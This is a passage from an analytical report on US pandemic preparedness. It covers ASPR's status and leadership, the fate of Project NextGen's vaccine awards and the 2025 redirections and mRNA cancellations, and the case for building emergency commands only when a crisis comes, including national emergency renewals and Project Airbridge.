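Several states challenged the wider reorganisation in court, and a federal judge issued an injunction that halted key parts of it. *Read the plan* (2026), a commentary on ASPR's strategy, reported that on 12 January 2026 ASPR was still a separate operating division and the proposed move was unresolved. The injunction is probably not the only reason ASPR stayed separate. Congress also gave ASPR its own appropriation for 2026, and the administration changed course that spring. *Highlights of the Administration's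 FY 2027 Budget* (2026), a summary by HFMA, an association of healthcare finance managers, says the budget "reestablishes" ASPR. ASPR was still operating under its own name on 22 October 2026, when its *HHS Seeks Experts to Help Strengthen the Nation's Health Preparedness* (2026) invited applications for two advisory committees.

ASPR kept its status but went a long time without a confirmed leader. GIH's *2025 Overview of Current Government Admin* (2025), a guide for health charities, listed the post of assistant secretary as vacant in July 2025. John Knox, the principal deputy, signed the 2027 budget request in an acting capacity. In April 2026, President Trump chose Sean Kaufman, a specialist in preventing the spread of infectious disease, for the job. Murphy's *(More) Recent Shifts in HHS Leadership* (2026) noted that the Senate health committee had not announced a hearing by mid-June.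 In October, Kaufman was speaking for ASPR as principal deputy, which suggests that the Senate had still not confirmed him.

A move to the CDC would not have solved this problem. Murphy reports that acting directors had run that agency since August 2025.

### The government's reasons and its critics

The administration gave efficiency as its reason for the reorganisation. HHS's *FY 2026 Budget in Brief* set out plans to reduce the department's operating divisions from 28 to 15, close five regional offices and centralise administrative work. The department expected to cut its workforce to about 90 percent of its pre-COVID-19 level and to save perhaps $3.1 billion a year.

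The administration also defended the cuts to preparedness by arguing that states and localities should take more responsibility. President Trump's Executive Order 14239, "Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness", gives them more of the task. ASPR's *Ready When America Needs Us* (2026), published that November, defends this change by arguing that local hospitals and emergency services reach a disaster first and that states and localities manage most emergencies. The federal government then provides backup through the National Disaster Medical System, a network of deployable medical teams and partner hospitals.

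In its 2027 request, ASPR applies the same reasoning to the Hospital Preparedness Program, which pays states and some cities $240 million a year to get their health systems ready for disasters. ASPR argues that the program has helped states for more than 20 years and that they can continue with their own resources. It also wants to end the Medical Reserve Corps because some of the corps' activities duplicate those of the National Disaster Medical System. But the same request would cut $12 million from that system, which backs up the states, and ASPR expects its national footprint to shrink somewhat while the states take on more responsibility.

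The administration still wants to fund some preparedness. Its request includes $325 million more for a reserve of the active ingredients of essential medicines, part of an effort to make more drugs in the United States. In effect, it prefers stockpiles and factories to staff and grants. Stockpiles are useful against a threat that officials have foreseen, but Operation Warp Speed had to develop and distribute a product that did not exist when the crisis began.

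Former officials objected mainly to the loss of ASPR's independence. In NOTUS's *A Little-Known Agency With a Big Role in Disaster Response*, two former ASPR employees and a former senior HHS official said the move could keep ASPR from preparing the government for emergencies. O'Connell said, "The Secretary is losing the Swiss Army knife that he has", and suggested that Kennedy did not know its value because he had hardly had to use it. She is not a neutral judge, because she had built up the agency and asked for its promotion. Her point is still strong, because a secretary who has not yet faced a large emergency sees the agency's cost every year but little of its benefit.

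The argument for state responsibility is much stronger for hospitals than for H-CORE. States can train their own hospital staff, and state officials know their hospitals better than federal officials do. A single state would struggle to negotiate with six vaccine companies or decide which factory gets scarce materials first, and fifty states trying to do so would bid against one another. ASPR's list of programs proposed for elimination in 2027 includes a reason for each, but H-CORE is not on the list because it no longer had a budget line.

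### The White House pandemic office

In December 2022 Congress created another standing body, the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, to advise the president and coordinate the agencies' preparations for pandemics. The Biden administration opened the office in the summer of 2023 under Paul Friedrichs, a physician and retired Air Force major general.

The office has two advantages over H-CORE. Only Congress can repeal the law that created it, and it is part of the White House, whose attention had helped the CAG get quick decisions. But it depends on the president to appoint a director and fill the posts. The law is still in force, but the office's staffing since January 2025 is unconfirmed, and it may have no staff.

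### The three offices year by year

The table places each office in the four states. The entries for practice are the most approximate, because agencies publish budgets more regularly than exercise results.

| Year | H-CORE | ASPR | White House office |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Authorised, funded, practised; many staff temporary or borrowed | In all four states | Authorised in December |
| 2023 | As in 2022, with a staffing plan from June | In all four states | Authorised; staffed from the summer |
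| 2024 | Authorised, funded, staffed; vaccine coordination offices deleted in July | In all four states | Authorised and staffed |
| 2025 | Authorised; funded until September; 34 posts; little sign of vaccine practice | Authorised, funded, practised; fewer staff and no confirmed head | Authorised; staffing unconfirmed |
| 2026 | Authorised; no budget line; posts probably moved | Authorised, funded, practised; still no confirmed head in October, it appears | Authorised; staffing unconfirmed |

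ASPR did get regular practice. Between October 2024 and October 2025, the HHS operations center was active on 52 days for 18 incidents, including tropical storms, an aircraft crash and four virus outbreaks. ASPR also led a four-day exercise called Tranquil Passport, in which more than 1,000 people from over 70 organisations rehearsed moving patients with dangerous infections between five American cities and Toronto. Regular practice should make people good at these difficult tasks, but they are quite different from choosing vaccine candidates, paying for factories in advance and delivering hundreds of millions of doses. ASPR describes no exercise of that kind in its account of the year's planning, though it also took part in White House exercises whose subjects it does not give.

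Some of the government's pandemic-era links with companies and healthcare providers are in better condition. BARDA maintains two standing consortia of companies, one for developing products and one for manufacturing them. It can use both through the same flexible type of contract that Operation Warp Speed used. ASPR has also replaced its old ordering portal for healthcare providers with a shared data system. A vaccine program launched today would not have to start from nothing, as the CAG's data team nearly did in 2020.

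ASPR's authority to direct other agencies is weaker. It has asked Congress for the power to assign tasks to other parts of HHS and to other departments during a health emergency. Without that power, ASPR would need the kind of backing two cabinet secretaries gave Operation Warp Speed. Its written plans are also unfinished. In the 2027 request, ASPR said the federally required plan for pandemics and infectious diseases was about 70 percent complete.

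## A successor program without a command: Project NextGen

H-CORE lost its vaccine development offices in July 2024, but another part of ASPR was still paying for new COVID-19 vaccines through Project NextGen, a $5 billion effort to develop better vaccines and treatments than those of the pandemic's first years. The Biden administration announced the program on 10 April 2023, fifteen months after the CAG dissolved, and set up no joint command for it. BARDA led it with the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), a part of NIH, according to HHS (2023). By November 2026 the government had dropped one of the program's large vaccine trials and apparently a second. Efficacy results from the best-funded trial were still months away.

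### Aims and money

In 2023 the existing vaccines still prevented most serious illness, but an HHS spokesperson quoted by Drug Topics said they were "less capable of reducing infections and transmission over time". All five antibody drugs developed for COVID-19 had lost their potency against new variants, and the FDA no longer authorised any of them, according to Healio (2023). NextGen therefore sought vaccines with longer and broader protection, vaccines that block infection in the nose and throat, and new antibodies. An injection in the arm produces relatively few antibodies in the lining of the nose, where the virus usually enters, so BARDA also backed nasal sprays and a pill.

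Congress had not voted new money for Project NextGen. In 2022, Republicans had blocked a White House request for billions of dollars in further pandemic funding, Axios reported. HHS instead took the program's $5 billion from funds meant for COVID-19 testing "and other priorities", according to a *Washington Post* report cited by Healio. Within two months, in the debt-ceiling deal of May 2023, the White House and congressional Republicans agreed to take back about $30 billion of unspent pandemic money. The deal spared some $5 billion for NextGen, according to Fortune (2023) and a White House official who spoke to Axios (2023).

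### How the awards worked

BARDA invited companies to apply through open calls, and career scientists reviewed the proposals. It made its later vaccine awards through the Rapid Response Partnership Vehicle, one of its standing consortia of companies. NIAID instead offered to run trials with vaccine developers, an arrangement that its *Project NextGen* described as "not a funding opportunity". NIH also gave $62.4 million in grants to researchers at seven universities working on vaccines against many coronaviruses at once, according to CBS News' *HHS redirects $500 million to Trump appointee's vaccine project, bypassing reviews*.

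The first large awards, in August 2023, totaled more than $1.4 billion. AABB's *ASPR Awards $1.4 Billion to Develop Future COVID-19 Therapies* (2023) lists $1 billion for BARDA's clinical trial network, $326 million for the drug company Regeneron to develop a preventive antibody, and $100 million for Global Health Investment Corporation, which invests in new health technologies.

In October, HHS (2023) announced another $500 million or more. It chose three vaccine candidates and paid their makers to plan trials. Most of the money went to sample storage, genetic sequencing and laboratory testing (over $240 million) and to new technologies (over $241 million). A large share of NextGen's early money therefore paid for trial capacity that any successful candidate could use, which is the kind of readiness a standing body is meant to provide.

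The largest awards to individual vaccine companies came in June 2024. BARDA offered up to $453 million to Vaxart for a vaccine pill, $34 million to CastleVax and $40 million to Cyanvac for nasal vaccines, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *BARDA Announces $500 Million Project NextGen Funding for Novel COVID-19 Vaccines* (2024). GeoVax received $24.3 million the same month. The four awards total $551 million, the figure CBS News gives for the companies entering Phase 2b trials.

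A Phase 2b trial is a mid-stage trial that can give early evidence of whether a vaccine prevents disease. Vaxart and GeoVax each planned one with 10,000 people. Some would receive the new vaccine and the rest an approved mRNA vaccine, which carries genetic instructions that cells use to make a viral protein. The researchers would compare how many people in each group caught COVID-19.

### Three awards from ceiling to outcome

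The headline figure for an award is usually its *ceiling*, the most the government might pay if every stage goes ahead. An *obligation* is money the government has legally committed. NextGen's ceilings could be much higher than its obligations.

The most extreme case is Codagenix, which was developing a nasal spray vaccine made from a weakened live virus under a contract worth up to $389 million. GHTC (2026), a coalition that promotes research on global health technologies, found in public spending data that BARDA had obligated only the first $10 million, or less than 3 percent. The coalition concluded that the award appeared to have ended in 2025, before BARDA funded the planned trial. It attributes this to the new administration's priorities. That is likely but not certain, because BARDA could also have declined to fund the next stage for scientific reasons.

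BARDA ended GeoVax's award on 11 April 2025, and the company lost a 10,000-person trial comparing its vaccine with an approved one. GeoVax's vaccine directs the immune system at more than one part of the virus and was meant partly for people whom existing vaccines protect poorly. The award could have grown to $45 million, and BARDA had a separate $343 million contract with a research company to run the trial, according to Fierce Biotech's *HHS abruptly terminates funding for Atlanta biotech’s next-gen vaccine study*. GeoVax's chief executive, David Dodd, called the decision "disappointing and surprising" but said the company would lose less than $750,000 a year. GeoVax was therefore in little financial danger, but it could hardly have paid for the trial itself. It continued smaller studies of the vaccine, including a fully enrolled one in healthy adults, as BioSpace reported.

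Vaxart's trial survived two interruptions but shrank by almost half. BARDA provided $65.7 million at first and planned to release the rest as the trial advanced, according to MLO's *BARDA awards up to $500 million in Project NextGen funding*. The company finished enrolling an initial safety group of 400 people in November 2024. In February 2025 the government ordered it to stop work, and Vaxart laid off 10 percent of its staff. The government lifted the order in late April.

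A second order came on 5 August, when Vaxart had enrolled about half of the 10,000 participants. Three weeks earlier, the trial's independent safety board had decided that the trial could continue unchanged. Vaxart told financial regulators that it had received no reason for the order, according to PharmTech's *BARDA Pulls Plug on Vaxart Oral COVID Vaccine Trial After mRNA Rollback* (2025). The company could still follow people who had already received a dose, which allowed the trial to continue. In November, Vaxart (2025) reported that enrolment had closed at about 5,400.

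BARDA released more money in June 2026, bringing the authorised total to $344.8 million, according to Vaxart (2026). The ceiling was about $460.7 million when the second order came, so the government may pay about three-quarters of the original price for a little over half the participants. This is presumably in part because a trial has large fixed costs, such as setting up sites and laboratories, which do not fall when enrolment stops early.

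The first results, released in July 2026, covered only the safety group. Vaxart (2026) reported no serious side effects related to either vaccine. Of the 201 people who took the pill, 33 developed symptomatic COVID-19, compared with 30 of the 199 who had the mRNA injection. The company pointed out that the group was too small to compare the vaccines' effectiveness. The rates of symptomatic illness differ by 1.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 7 points in either direction, so the pill could be noticeably better or worse than the injection.

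The main results have slipped from late 2026 to mid-2027. Vaxart says this is because thousands of samples still need processing, many of them in laboratories that work with BARDA (Garza, 2026, *Vaxart Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*). The company expects its cash to last into the second quarter of 2027, so it may need more money around when the results arrive.

### How much of the $5 billion HHS used

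The best available total comes from Vianca Rodriguez Feliciano, an HHS spokesperson who was criticising the program. She told CBS News in May 2025 that NextGen had spent $1.63 billion on vaccines and $1.19 billion on treatments, which adds up to $2.82 billion, or about 56 percent of the $5 billion. The figure is unaudited, and "spent" might mean paid, obligated or awarded. The definition greatly affects the total, since Codagenix alone would count as $389 million by its ceiling but $10 million by its obligation.

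If the total excludes the $500 million that HHS moved to another program that month, about $1.7 billion falls outside both figures. The true total has also changed since then, because BARDA has cancelled some work and released more money to Vaxart.

By late 2026, the program had produced little that a patient could use. None of the three vaccines above had reached the market, and only Vaxart's had results from a NextGen-funded trial. The fate of the CastleVax and Cyanvac trials is less clear. The laboratory capacity has been of some use, since Vaxart relies on it to handle its samples.

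### The transfer to Generation Gold Standard

On 1 May 2025 HHS and NIH announced Generation Gold Standard, a program to develop "universal" vaccines, which would protect against many strains of influenza or coronavirus. Its candidate vaccines contain whole viruses inactivated with the chemical beta-propiolactone. NIAID developed the technology, and the government owns it. HHS planned to start trials of universal influenza vaccines in 2026 and aimed for FDA approval in 2029 (HHS 2025).

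The $500 million came from NextGen. HHS described the new program as covering both influenza and coronaviruses, but according to emails seen by CBS News, all of the money was assigned to an influenza project. In those emails, Noah Miller, a special assistant to Secretary Kennedy, ordered BARDA and NIH officials to redirect the money. The usual reviews by career scientists did not take place. Of the two researchers behind the vaccine, Matthew Memoli had just served as acting head of NIH, and Jeffery Taubenberger was acting head of NIAID and held a patent on the technology.

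HHS said its leaders had made the decision together. It argued that NextGen had been wasteful and had neglected threats other than COVID-19, and that research inside the government would be more transparent and free of commercial conflicts of interest. The complaint about scope is partly fair, because a program restricted to one family of viruses would offer limited help in an influenza pandemic. The claim about transparency is hard to accept because officials bypassed the reviews normally used to choose which project to fund.

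The idea of a universal vaccine had support outside the administration. Bill Cassidy, the Republican chair of the Senate health committee, welcomed the program in the committee's *Chair Cassidy Applauds HHS, NIH Initiative to Develop Universal Vaccine Platform*. The Center for Global Development's *Don’t Put All Your Vaccine Shots in the Egg Basket* praised the goal but objected to backing a single technology. Only one of the 13 universal influenza candidates it counted used whole inactivated virus, and none had gone beyond Phase 2. mRNA vaccines, which many people considered speculative before 2020, supplied more than 90 percent of American COVID-19 vaccinations. The case for backing several technologies, as Operation Warp Speed did, is at least as strong for a universal influenza vaccine as it was for COVID-19 vaccines.

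### The mRNA cancellations of August 2025

On 5 August 2025, the day of Vaxart's second stop-work order, HHS announced that BARDA would wind down its mRNA vaccine development, affecting 22 projects worth nearly $500 million. This sum is separate from the $500 million moved in May, and at most part of it belonged to NextGen. Roll Call's *HHS phases out mRNA vaccine trials for COVID-19, bird flu* treats the cancellations as separate from the phase-out of NextGen trials, which was already under way.

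The table covers the parts of the announcement for which there is some evidence either way.

| Part of the announcement | Connection with NextGen |
|---|---|
| Moderna and the University of Texas Medical Branch | None; the contract dates from January 2023 and was for a vaccine against filoviruses, the family that includes Ebola |
| Emory University | Unclear; its mRNA work included a nasal influenza vaccine |
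| Tiba Biotech | Unclear; the company said its project did not involve an mRNA product |
| Investments by BARDA Ventures | Partial; NextGen had given $100 million to the company that manages this fund |
| Proposals from Pfizer, Sanofi Pasteur, Gritstone and others | Possible; some came through the consortium NextGen used, but BARDA had not yet funded them |

BioSpace's *RFK Jr. Axes 22 mRNA Vaccine Projects Under BARDA* gives the date and purpose of the Moderna contract. Science News' *mRNA vaccines hold promise for many diseases* reports that a handful of the 22 projects concerned new ways to give the vaccines, such as an inhaled powder or a patch, and that some of the 22 seemed to have ended already. The nearly $500 million figure therefore probably overstates how much active research stopped that day.

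Vaxart's trial did belong to NextGen, but HHS did not list it and the pill is not an mRNA vaccine. When Fierce Biotech asked why the government had stopped the trial, an HHS spokesperson replied with a link to the mRNA announcement. The only obvious connection is that the trial used an mRNA vaccine for comparison.

Kennedy's stated reason was that mRNA vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections like COVID and flu", according to HHS. Roll Call reported that research had found the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines more than 90 percent effective against serious illness or death. The two statements partly concern different outcomes. Protection against infection fades, as HHS had said when it launched NextGen, but protection against serious illness is the main reason for giving the vaccines. The weakness Kennedy named was also a good reason to continue NextGen's trials,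 several of which tested vaccines designed to correct it.

Other critics worried more about speed. An expert quoted by ABC News (2025) said that mRNA is one of the few technologies that can produce a vaccine very quickly in a pandemic, and that companies could no longer rely on the government to support it. The Center for Global Development puts the time from genetic sequence to manufacture at two to six months for mRNA COVID-19 vaccines, compared with six to eight months for influenza vaccines grown in eggs. HHS said it would favour whole-virus vaccines instead. These may give broader protection, but the first doses against a new virus would probably take longer to arrive.

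HHS let some final-stage contracts finish and did not change mRNA research elsewhere in the department, but it will start no new mRNA vaccine projects through BARDA.

### The comparison with Operation Warp Speed

When NextGen began, Drug Topics likened its partnership with companies to Operation Warp Speed. Operation Warp Speed had an authorised vaccine within seven months, whereas NextGen took about fourteen months to make its largest vaccine award. The two programs differed in at least four ways besides NextGen's lack of a command, so that lack may not explain the slower pace.

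A command might have saved time by settling disputes quickly, as Operation Warp Speed's leaders did. Two permanent agencies in one department ran NextGen alongside their other work. The delay hurt the program because Vaxart enrolled its first 400 participants only in November 2024, two months before a new administration took office. If the large trials had started a year earlier, they could have enrolled most of their participants before the new administration had the power to stop them.

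Permanent agencies are not always this slow. HHS invested in the Janssen and Moderna vaccines within weeks of the pandemic's arrival, before there was a command. The obvious difference is that Project NextGen was less urgent. By 2023 Americans had vaccines that prevented most severe cases, and in January of that year Axios reported that fewer than 18 percent of adults had taken the updated booster. Officials had time for open competitions and full reviews, and little reason to skip them.

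NextGen's scientific task was also harder. The trials of 2020 compared vaccines with a placebo in people who mostly had no immunity, so a good vaccine produced a large difference early. NextGen's candidates had to match or beat a working vaccine in a population that had already been exposed to the virus many times. Such a trial needs more people or more time, whether or not a command runs it.

The two programs also paid companies differently. The Center for Global Development distinguishes "push" funding, which covers a developer's costs in advance, from "pull" funding, which pays for results. Operation Warp Speed used both, and its advance order from Pfizer was pull funding. NextGen's main vaccine awards paid for trials and did not promise to buy doses. A company whose vaccine succeeded would have to find customers in a market where few people wanted another COVID-19 vaccine. Vaxart has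 partly addressed this problem through a licensing agreement now held by Sanofi, which would pay Vaxart $50 million if Sanofi decides to take up the vaccine.

NextGen released its money in stages, which protected taxpayers if a vaccine failed but also made the program cheap to abandon. The government could drop Codagenix after committing only $10 million. Stopping Operation Warp Speed early would have wasted far more because it paid for manufacturing in advance.

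The loss of political backing explains the cancellations most directly. President Trump has credited Operation Warp Speed with saving millions of lives, and President Biden kept most of it under another name. NextGen was a Biden program, and control of its money passed to a health secretary who distrusted much of the technology it supported. A joint command would have offered limited protection because it would have answered to the same president, and probably to the same secretary. Generation Gold Standard had no joint command either, yet it got $500 million quickly because the department's leaders wanted it.

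Most plausibly, low urgency and difficult science made NextGen slow, and the change of administration then stopped much of it. The lack of a command may have added to the delay, but nobody can say by how much, because all of these conditions changed together between 2020 and 2023 and there is only one NextGen. Isolating the effect of a command would require a similar program that had a command but no acute emergency, or one as urgent as Warp Speed that had no command. HHS's early investments in 2020 come closest to the second case, but they cover only the first weeks, before anyone had to coordinate factories, trials and deliveries on a national scale.

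## The argument for building a command when the crisis comes

Project NextGen's slow progress cannot show how much a command adds to a vaccine program, so the case for ad hoc commands has to rest on a more general argument. It has four premises:

1. Governments cannot foresee the next emergency well enough to design the right body for it now.
2. A crisis brings money, attention and talent that no peacetime office can keep.
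3. A body that closes after the crisis does not entrench emergency power.
4. A government can assemble a command in time to prevent most of the harm.

The first three premises are reasons to prefer a temporary command, but waiting is safe only if the fourth is true as well.

### Designing a body for an unknown emergency

Alexander Hamilton gave a version of the first premise in *The Federalist* in 1787, arguing that nobody can foresee every kind of national emergency or the means each will require. But he concluded that the government should hold very broad powers in advance. The premise can therefore support standing authority as easily as a command built when the crisis comes.

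The vaccine program is better evidence for waiting until a crisis to build a command. Hall and Packard write that no playbook or standard procedure existed for its mission. The fastest earlier vaccine, for mumps, had taken more than four years to reach the market, so a planner in 2019 would have been unlikely to design an office to deliver one in seven months. The mission also kept growing after the first vaccines arrived.

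The Strategic National Stockpile, a federal reserve of medicines and medical supplies, shows how a standing arrangement can fall short. *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned To Respond Effectively to the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2023), an audit by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers the stockpile's work from January to June 2020. The staff used established procedures to distribute their limited supplies effectively, but they could not meet the demand, for reasons that HHS OIG considered outside the stockpile's control.

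This supports the premise less than it may seem to. The stockpile had too few supplies, but the need for masks in a respiratory pandemic was foreseeable, and the country had been through an influenza pandemic only eleven years earlier. An emergency can be surprising in its details and still create predictable needs, such as contracts, data systems and trained staff. The CDC's 2016 contract with McKesson was useful in 2020 even though nobody in 2016 knew which disease would come next.

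The Miller Center's *Emergencies, Congress, and the Executive* describes why it is hard for lawmakers to write a legal definition of an emergency. A narrow definition may leave the president without authority when many people think it is needed, while a loose one will lead presidents to use the powers too often. Whoever writes the mission of a standing body has a similar problem. H-CORE's mission grew from COVID-19 products to emergencies of many kinds. That is broad enough to still apply when the threat changes, but it gives the staff little idea of what to practise.

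The first premise therefore holds for a command's leadership and exact tasks, which a government can sensibly leave open until the emergency, but it is a much less convincing reason to put off arranging contracts, data links and training.

### Money, attention and talent

The second premise is the best supported by the record. Hall and Packard themselves doubt that all of the program's methods would work without emergency money.

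Their article gives examples of what the program's resources made possible. Leaders made decisions on the spot, without the usual chain of written staff reviews. Lawyers worked alongside the contracting teams from early on to deal with legal problems before they delayed an agreement. Military officers worked inside vaccine factories and helped find missing supplies. The Army Corps of Engineers supported $1.2 billion of industrial expansion and worked with local governments to speed up permits, which cut months from several construction schedules.

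A peacetime office would struggle to keep such people, because a four-star general and a former head of vaccines at a large drug company are unlikely to spend years waiting for a pandemic. H-CORE's history also supports the premise, since the office lost its budget line less than four years after it opened.

But money can arrive well before the people who know how to spend it. The biological defence office that helped buy the vaccines waited about a year for extra staff.

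Emergency money is also hard to control. In a 2026 review of pandemic spending, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the department's Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had allowed more than $13 billion in improper payments, according to HSToday's *FEMA COVID-19 Pandemic Response Allowed More Than $13 Billion in Improper Payments* (2026). Improper payments include those without adequate records as well as fraud, so the government did not necessarily lose the whole sum. In April 2026, 22 of the inspector general's 45 recommendations from earlier audits of this spending remained open.

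The extra attention does not last, either. Axios reported that after Congress refused further pandemic money in 2022, the government stopped taking on financial risk for new COVID-19 vaccines and treatments. A temporary command can use the money and attention a crisis brings, but it cannot ensure that they continue until the threat is over.

### Emergency power after the command closes

The third premise responds to an old fear that officials given exceptional powers in a crisis will keep them afterwards. *The Law of the Exception* (Ferejohn and Pasquino, 2004) compares two ways of granting such powers. In the Roman republic, the consuls could appoint a dictator for at most six months. The dictator had great power but was supposed to restore the existing constitution, not change it. Modern democracies more often pass ordinary statutes that give the executive special powers for a limited time.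 One risk of this model is that the special powers become part of the ordinary law.

Operation Warp Speed somewhat resembled the Roman model. It had named leaders and a narrow task, and the two departments closed it on the date they had set in April 2021. But a dictator's powers ended with the office, whereas the program borrowed its powers from permanent departments, which kept them after the program closed and its officers left.

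The PREP Act lets the Secretary of HHS protect companies and health workers from most lawsuits over emergency vaccines and treatments. HHS's *12th Amendment to Declaration Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act* (2024) extended this protection for COVID-19 products until 31 December 2029. Unless HHS ends it early, the protection will outlast Operation Warp Speed by at least eight years. HHS did not need a permanent command to extend it after the temporary one ended.

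American national emergencies offer a longer record of what end dates achieve. In 1973 a Senate committee began examining the emergencies in force, as Becky Little recounts on the History Channel's website. It found four outdated ones, including the banking emergency Franklin Roosevelt declared in 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended all four. Under the Act, a new emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it.

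In practice, presidents routinely renew national emergencies. President Carter declared an emergency over Iran on 14 November 1979, during the Tehran hostage crisis. Lawfare's *Emergencies Without End* counted the 2017 renewal as the 38th, at a time when 28 emergencies were in force. President Trump extended the Iran emergency for another year on 3 November 2026, the 47th renewal by the same count. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026) says the emergency continues because relations with Iran have not returned to normal and the two countries are still carrying out agreements from 1981. Lawfare also found that Congress does not meet to consider ending emergencies, so it provides little check on these renewals.

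The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists the emergencies in order of declaration. The first 33 date from November 1979 to 14 September 2001. By June 2026:

- presidents had revoked or terminated 22 of them;
- nine were still in force;
- one had expired under the annual rule;
- one, from April 1980, had apparently never been either renewed or ended.

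The emergency that expired, in 2013, protected Russian assets connected with a nuclear agreement. President Obama had declared a new emergency in 2012 that protected the same assets. Another emergency, concerning Iran, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal came late, and it is in force again today. Most of these emergencies did end, but almost always because a president ended them, not because of the automatic end date. Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional scholar, has proposed requiring a larger majority in the legislature for each renewal.

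A long emergency is not necessarily an abuse. The two Iran emergencies are the legal basis for many American sanctions, which Congress has been content to leave in place. The Miller Center suggests that some long-lived "crisis" laws may be ordinary grants of power under the wrong name. A more worrying possibility is that a president will use an emergency for something only loosely connected with it. The Heritage Foundation's *The Constitution and Emergencies* gives the example of President Biden, who claimed the power to forgive student loans by relying on President Trump's COVID-19 emergency and a law passed after the attacks of September 2001. The foundation is conservative and opposed the policy, but the Supreme Court also rejected it in 2023.

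That ruling is an example of the checks that can survive a crisis. *The Bound Executive* (2021), an article in the *International Journal of Constitutional Law*, uses many countries' pandemic responses to test the claim that emergencies free executives from control. It concludes that courts, legislatures and regional governments continued to constrain many executives.

A closing date therefore has some value as a limit on the command itself, but it offers little protection against the spread of emergency power. The date held in 2021 partly because Defense wanted its officers back and HHS had agreed to take the work. Few people in government have a similar reason to give up a useful legal power. H-CORE's decline also weakens the case for a temporary command, because it shows that a permanent office does not always accumulate power.

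### Assembling a command in time

GAO called the CAG a "quickly built and effective partnership". The administration announced it about nine weeks after President Trump declared a national emergency, which was soon enough for a vaccine program to do a great deal of good.

The command was new in May, but it had months to prepare because it could not distribute a vaccine until the trials were over. Other emergency commands may not have that advantage. By December, the program's planners had rehearsed its most difficult task, distributing and giving the vaccines, in five exercises with representatives from 64 states, territories and cities, 24 federal agencies and 13 companies or other industry partners. According to Hall and Packard, the exercises helped the planners identify 84 actions for each vaccine, from the application for emergency authorisation to the arrival of doses at vaccination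 sites.

Even with this much time, the start was confusing for some of the companies. Two vaccine makers complained to GAO of repeated reporting requests and unclear responsibility. They said the requests had at times distracted them, though coordination later improved.

Other companies gave more favourable accounts. One said regular contact with federal agencies had helped it keep improving its plans for the vaccine rollout. Another said the agencies had given it guidance, feedback and resources at every stage of its trials. The program had a team for each company, led by an HHS official, which met the company every day in the autumn of 2020. This arrangement probably resolved much of the early confusion, although GAO does not say when the two companies noticed an improvement.

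The complaints are fairly mild, and nobody has shown that the problems they describe delayed a vaccine. For the fourth premise, the timing of these problems matters more than their severity. A new command is likely to be most confused in its first weeks, while people are still learning who is responsible for what. The vaccine program had time to correct these problems before the first doses were ready. In a faster emergency, the most important decisions might have to be made during those first weeks.

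A command also cannot quickly create industrial capacity, although it can decide who uses existing capacity first. Priority orders under the Defense Production Act helped one vaccine company obtain lipids, bags and filters. But the handbook that Defense officials kept for newcomers warned that the Act was "not a miracle solution". Even before the pandemic, the United States had limited capacity for filling and packaging injectable drugs. When the government used that capacity for vaccines, less remained for other life-saving medicines.

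### Project Airbridge and selection bias

People cite Operation Warp Speed as a model because it worked, which introduces *selection bias*, the error of drawing a general conclusion from cases chosen for their results. If governments improvised many efforts in 2020 and people remember mainly the successful one, its success is weak evidence that the next command will work.

Luck with the science also affects how people remember the program. Many doubted that any vaccine would be ready by the end of 2020. If all the early trials had failed, people would probably remember the program as an expensive mistake, even with the same leaders and the same daily meetings.

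Project Airbridge is a useful comparison because the same administration improvised it in the same spring, with strong White House backing. It was part of a federal supply-chain task force's effort to find masks, gloves and gowns for health workers. Jared Kushner, President Trump's son-in-law and senior adviser, played a large part in it, according to Government Executive's *Coronavirus Roundup* (2023). FEMA paid to fly the equipment from overseas factories to American medical distributors. The flights took about four days, compared with about 36 by sea. The first landed in New York on 29 March 2020 and the last in Ohio on 30 June.

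The homeland security inspector general found in *FEMA Did Not Provide Sufficient Oversight of Project Airbridge* that FEMA went from the idea to the first flights in about a week, and that it had not checked how much the distributors could obtain through their own supply chains. HSToday, a news site on homeland security, reports that the distributors already had large and growing stocks. FEMA spent $237.6 million to move about 1.1 billion items, or roughly 22 cents for each glove, mask or gown.

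In return for the free flights, the distributors had agreed to send at least half of the equipment to customers in places that FEMA and HHS considered most in need. The auditors could confirm that health facilities there had received only 35 percent of it. FEMA had not set up adequate controls to check, so the true share may have been higher. The auditors concluded that the project "appears to have had little impact" on the most serious shortages and that the money might have done more good elsewhere.

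FEMA disagreed with some of this and pointed to reports of disrupted supplies and hospitals without enough equipment. The auditors replied that they accepted there were shortages but questioned whether the flights had been an effective way to relieve them. The auditors' argument is stronger, because a severe shortage in hospitals does not show that distributors needed help with transport, and FEMA could not show where much of the equipment went.

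Airbridge started far more quickly than Operation Warp Speed, but FEMA knew too little about the commercial market it was intervening in, and its agreements gave it little power over the distributors. Operation Warp Speed could rely on permanent agencies whose staff already knew the vaccine companies. It also had stronger agreements in at least some cases, such as its conditional order from Pfizer.

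FEMA is a permanent agency, so the failure counts against standing bodies as well as improvisation. Delivering supplies after hurricanes is one of FEMA's ordinary tasks, yet HSToday reports that an earlier audit found it had lost track of about 38 percent of its shipments to Puerto Rico after Hurricanes Irma and Maria. FEMA had never before led the national response to a pandemic. An agency can exist for years and still lack the right skills for an emergency, or do its regular work badly.

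All responsibility for the rest of the supply-chain effort passed to HHS between July and September 2020, according to The Hill's *Government watchdog finds supply shortages are harming US coronavirus response*. That September, shortages of swabs, chemicals and other testing supplies were still contributing to delays in test results. GAO feared that HHS might be unable to deal with new supply problems and urged it to document immediately who would be responsible for what. The departments prepared more carefully for the CAG's transfer a year later, although HHS still lacked staff.

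Temporary efforts can also end before anyone has fully examined them. The Airbridge audit came out more than two and a half years after the last flight. The inspector general recommended that FEMA justify each future partnership of this kind in writing, including its costs and the alternatives, and adopt rules for enforceable agreements. FEMA accepted both recommendations but expected to take until the end of 2024 to carry them out, and a new emergency before then could have led to the same mistakes.

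Airbridge and the supply-chain handover show that urgency, money and access to the White House were not enough for success in 2020, although admirers of Operation Warp Speed often give these as the reasons it worked. How often improvised commands fail remains unclear, because these are only two examples from one country and auditors are more likely to publish findings about projects that have gone wrong.

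### The emergencies that suit an ad hoc command

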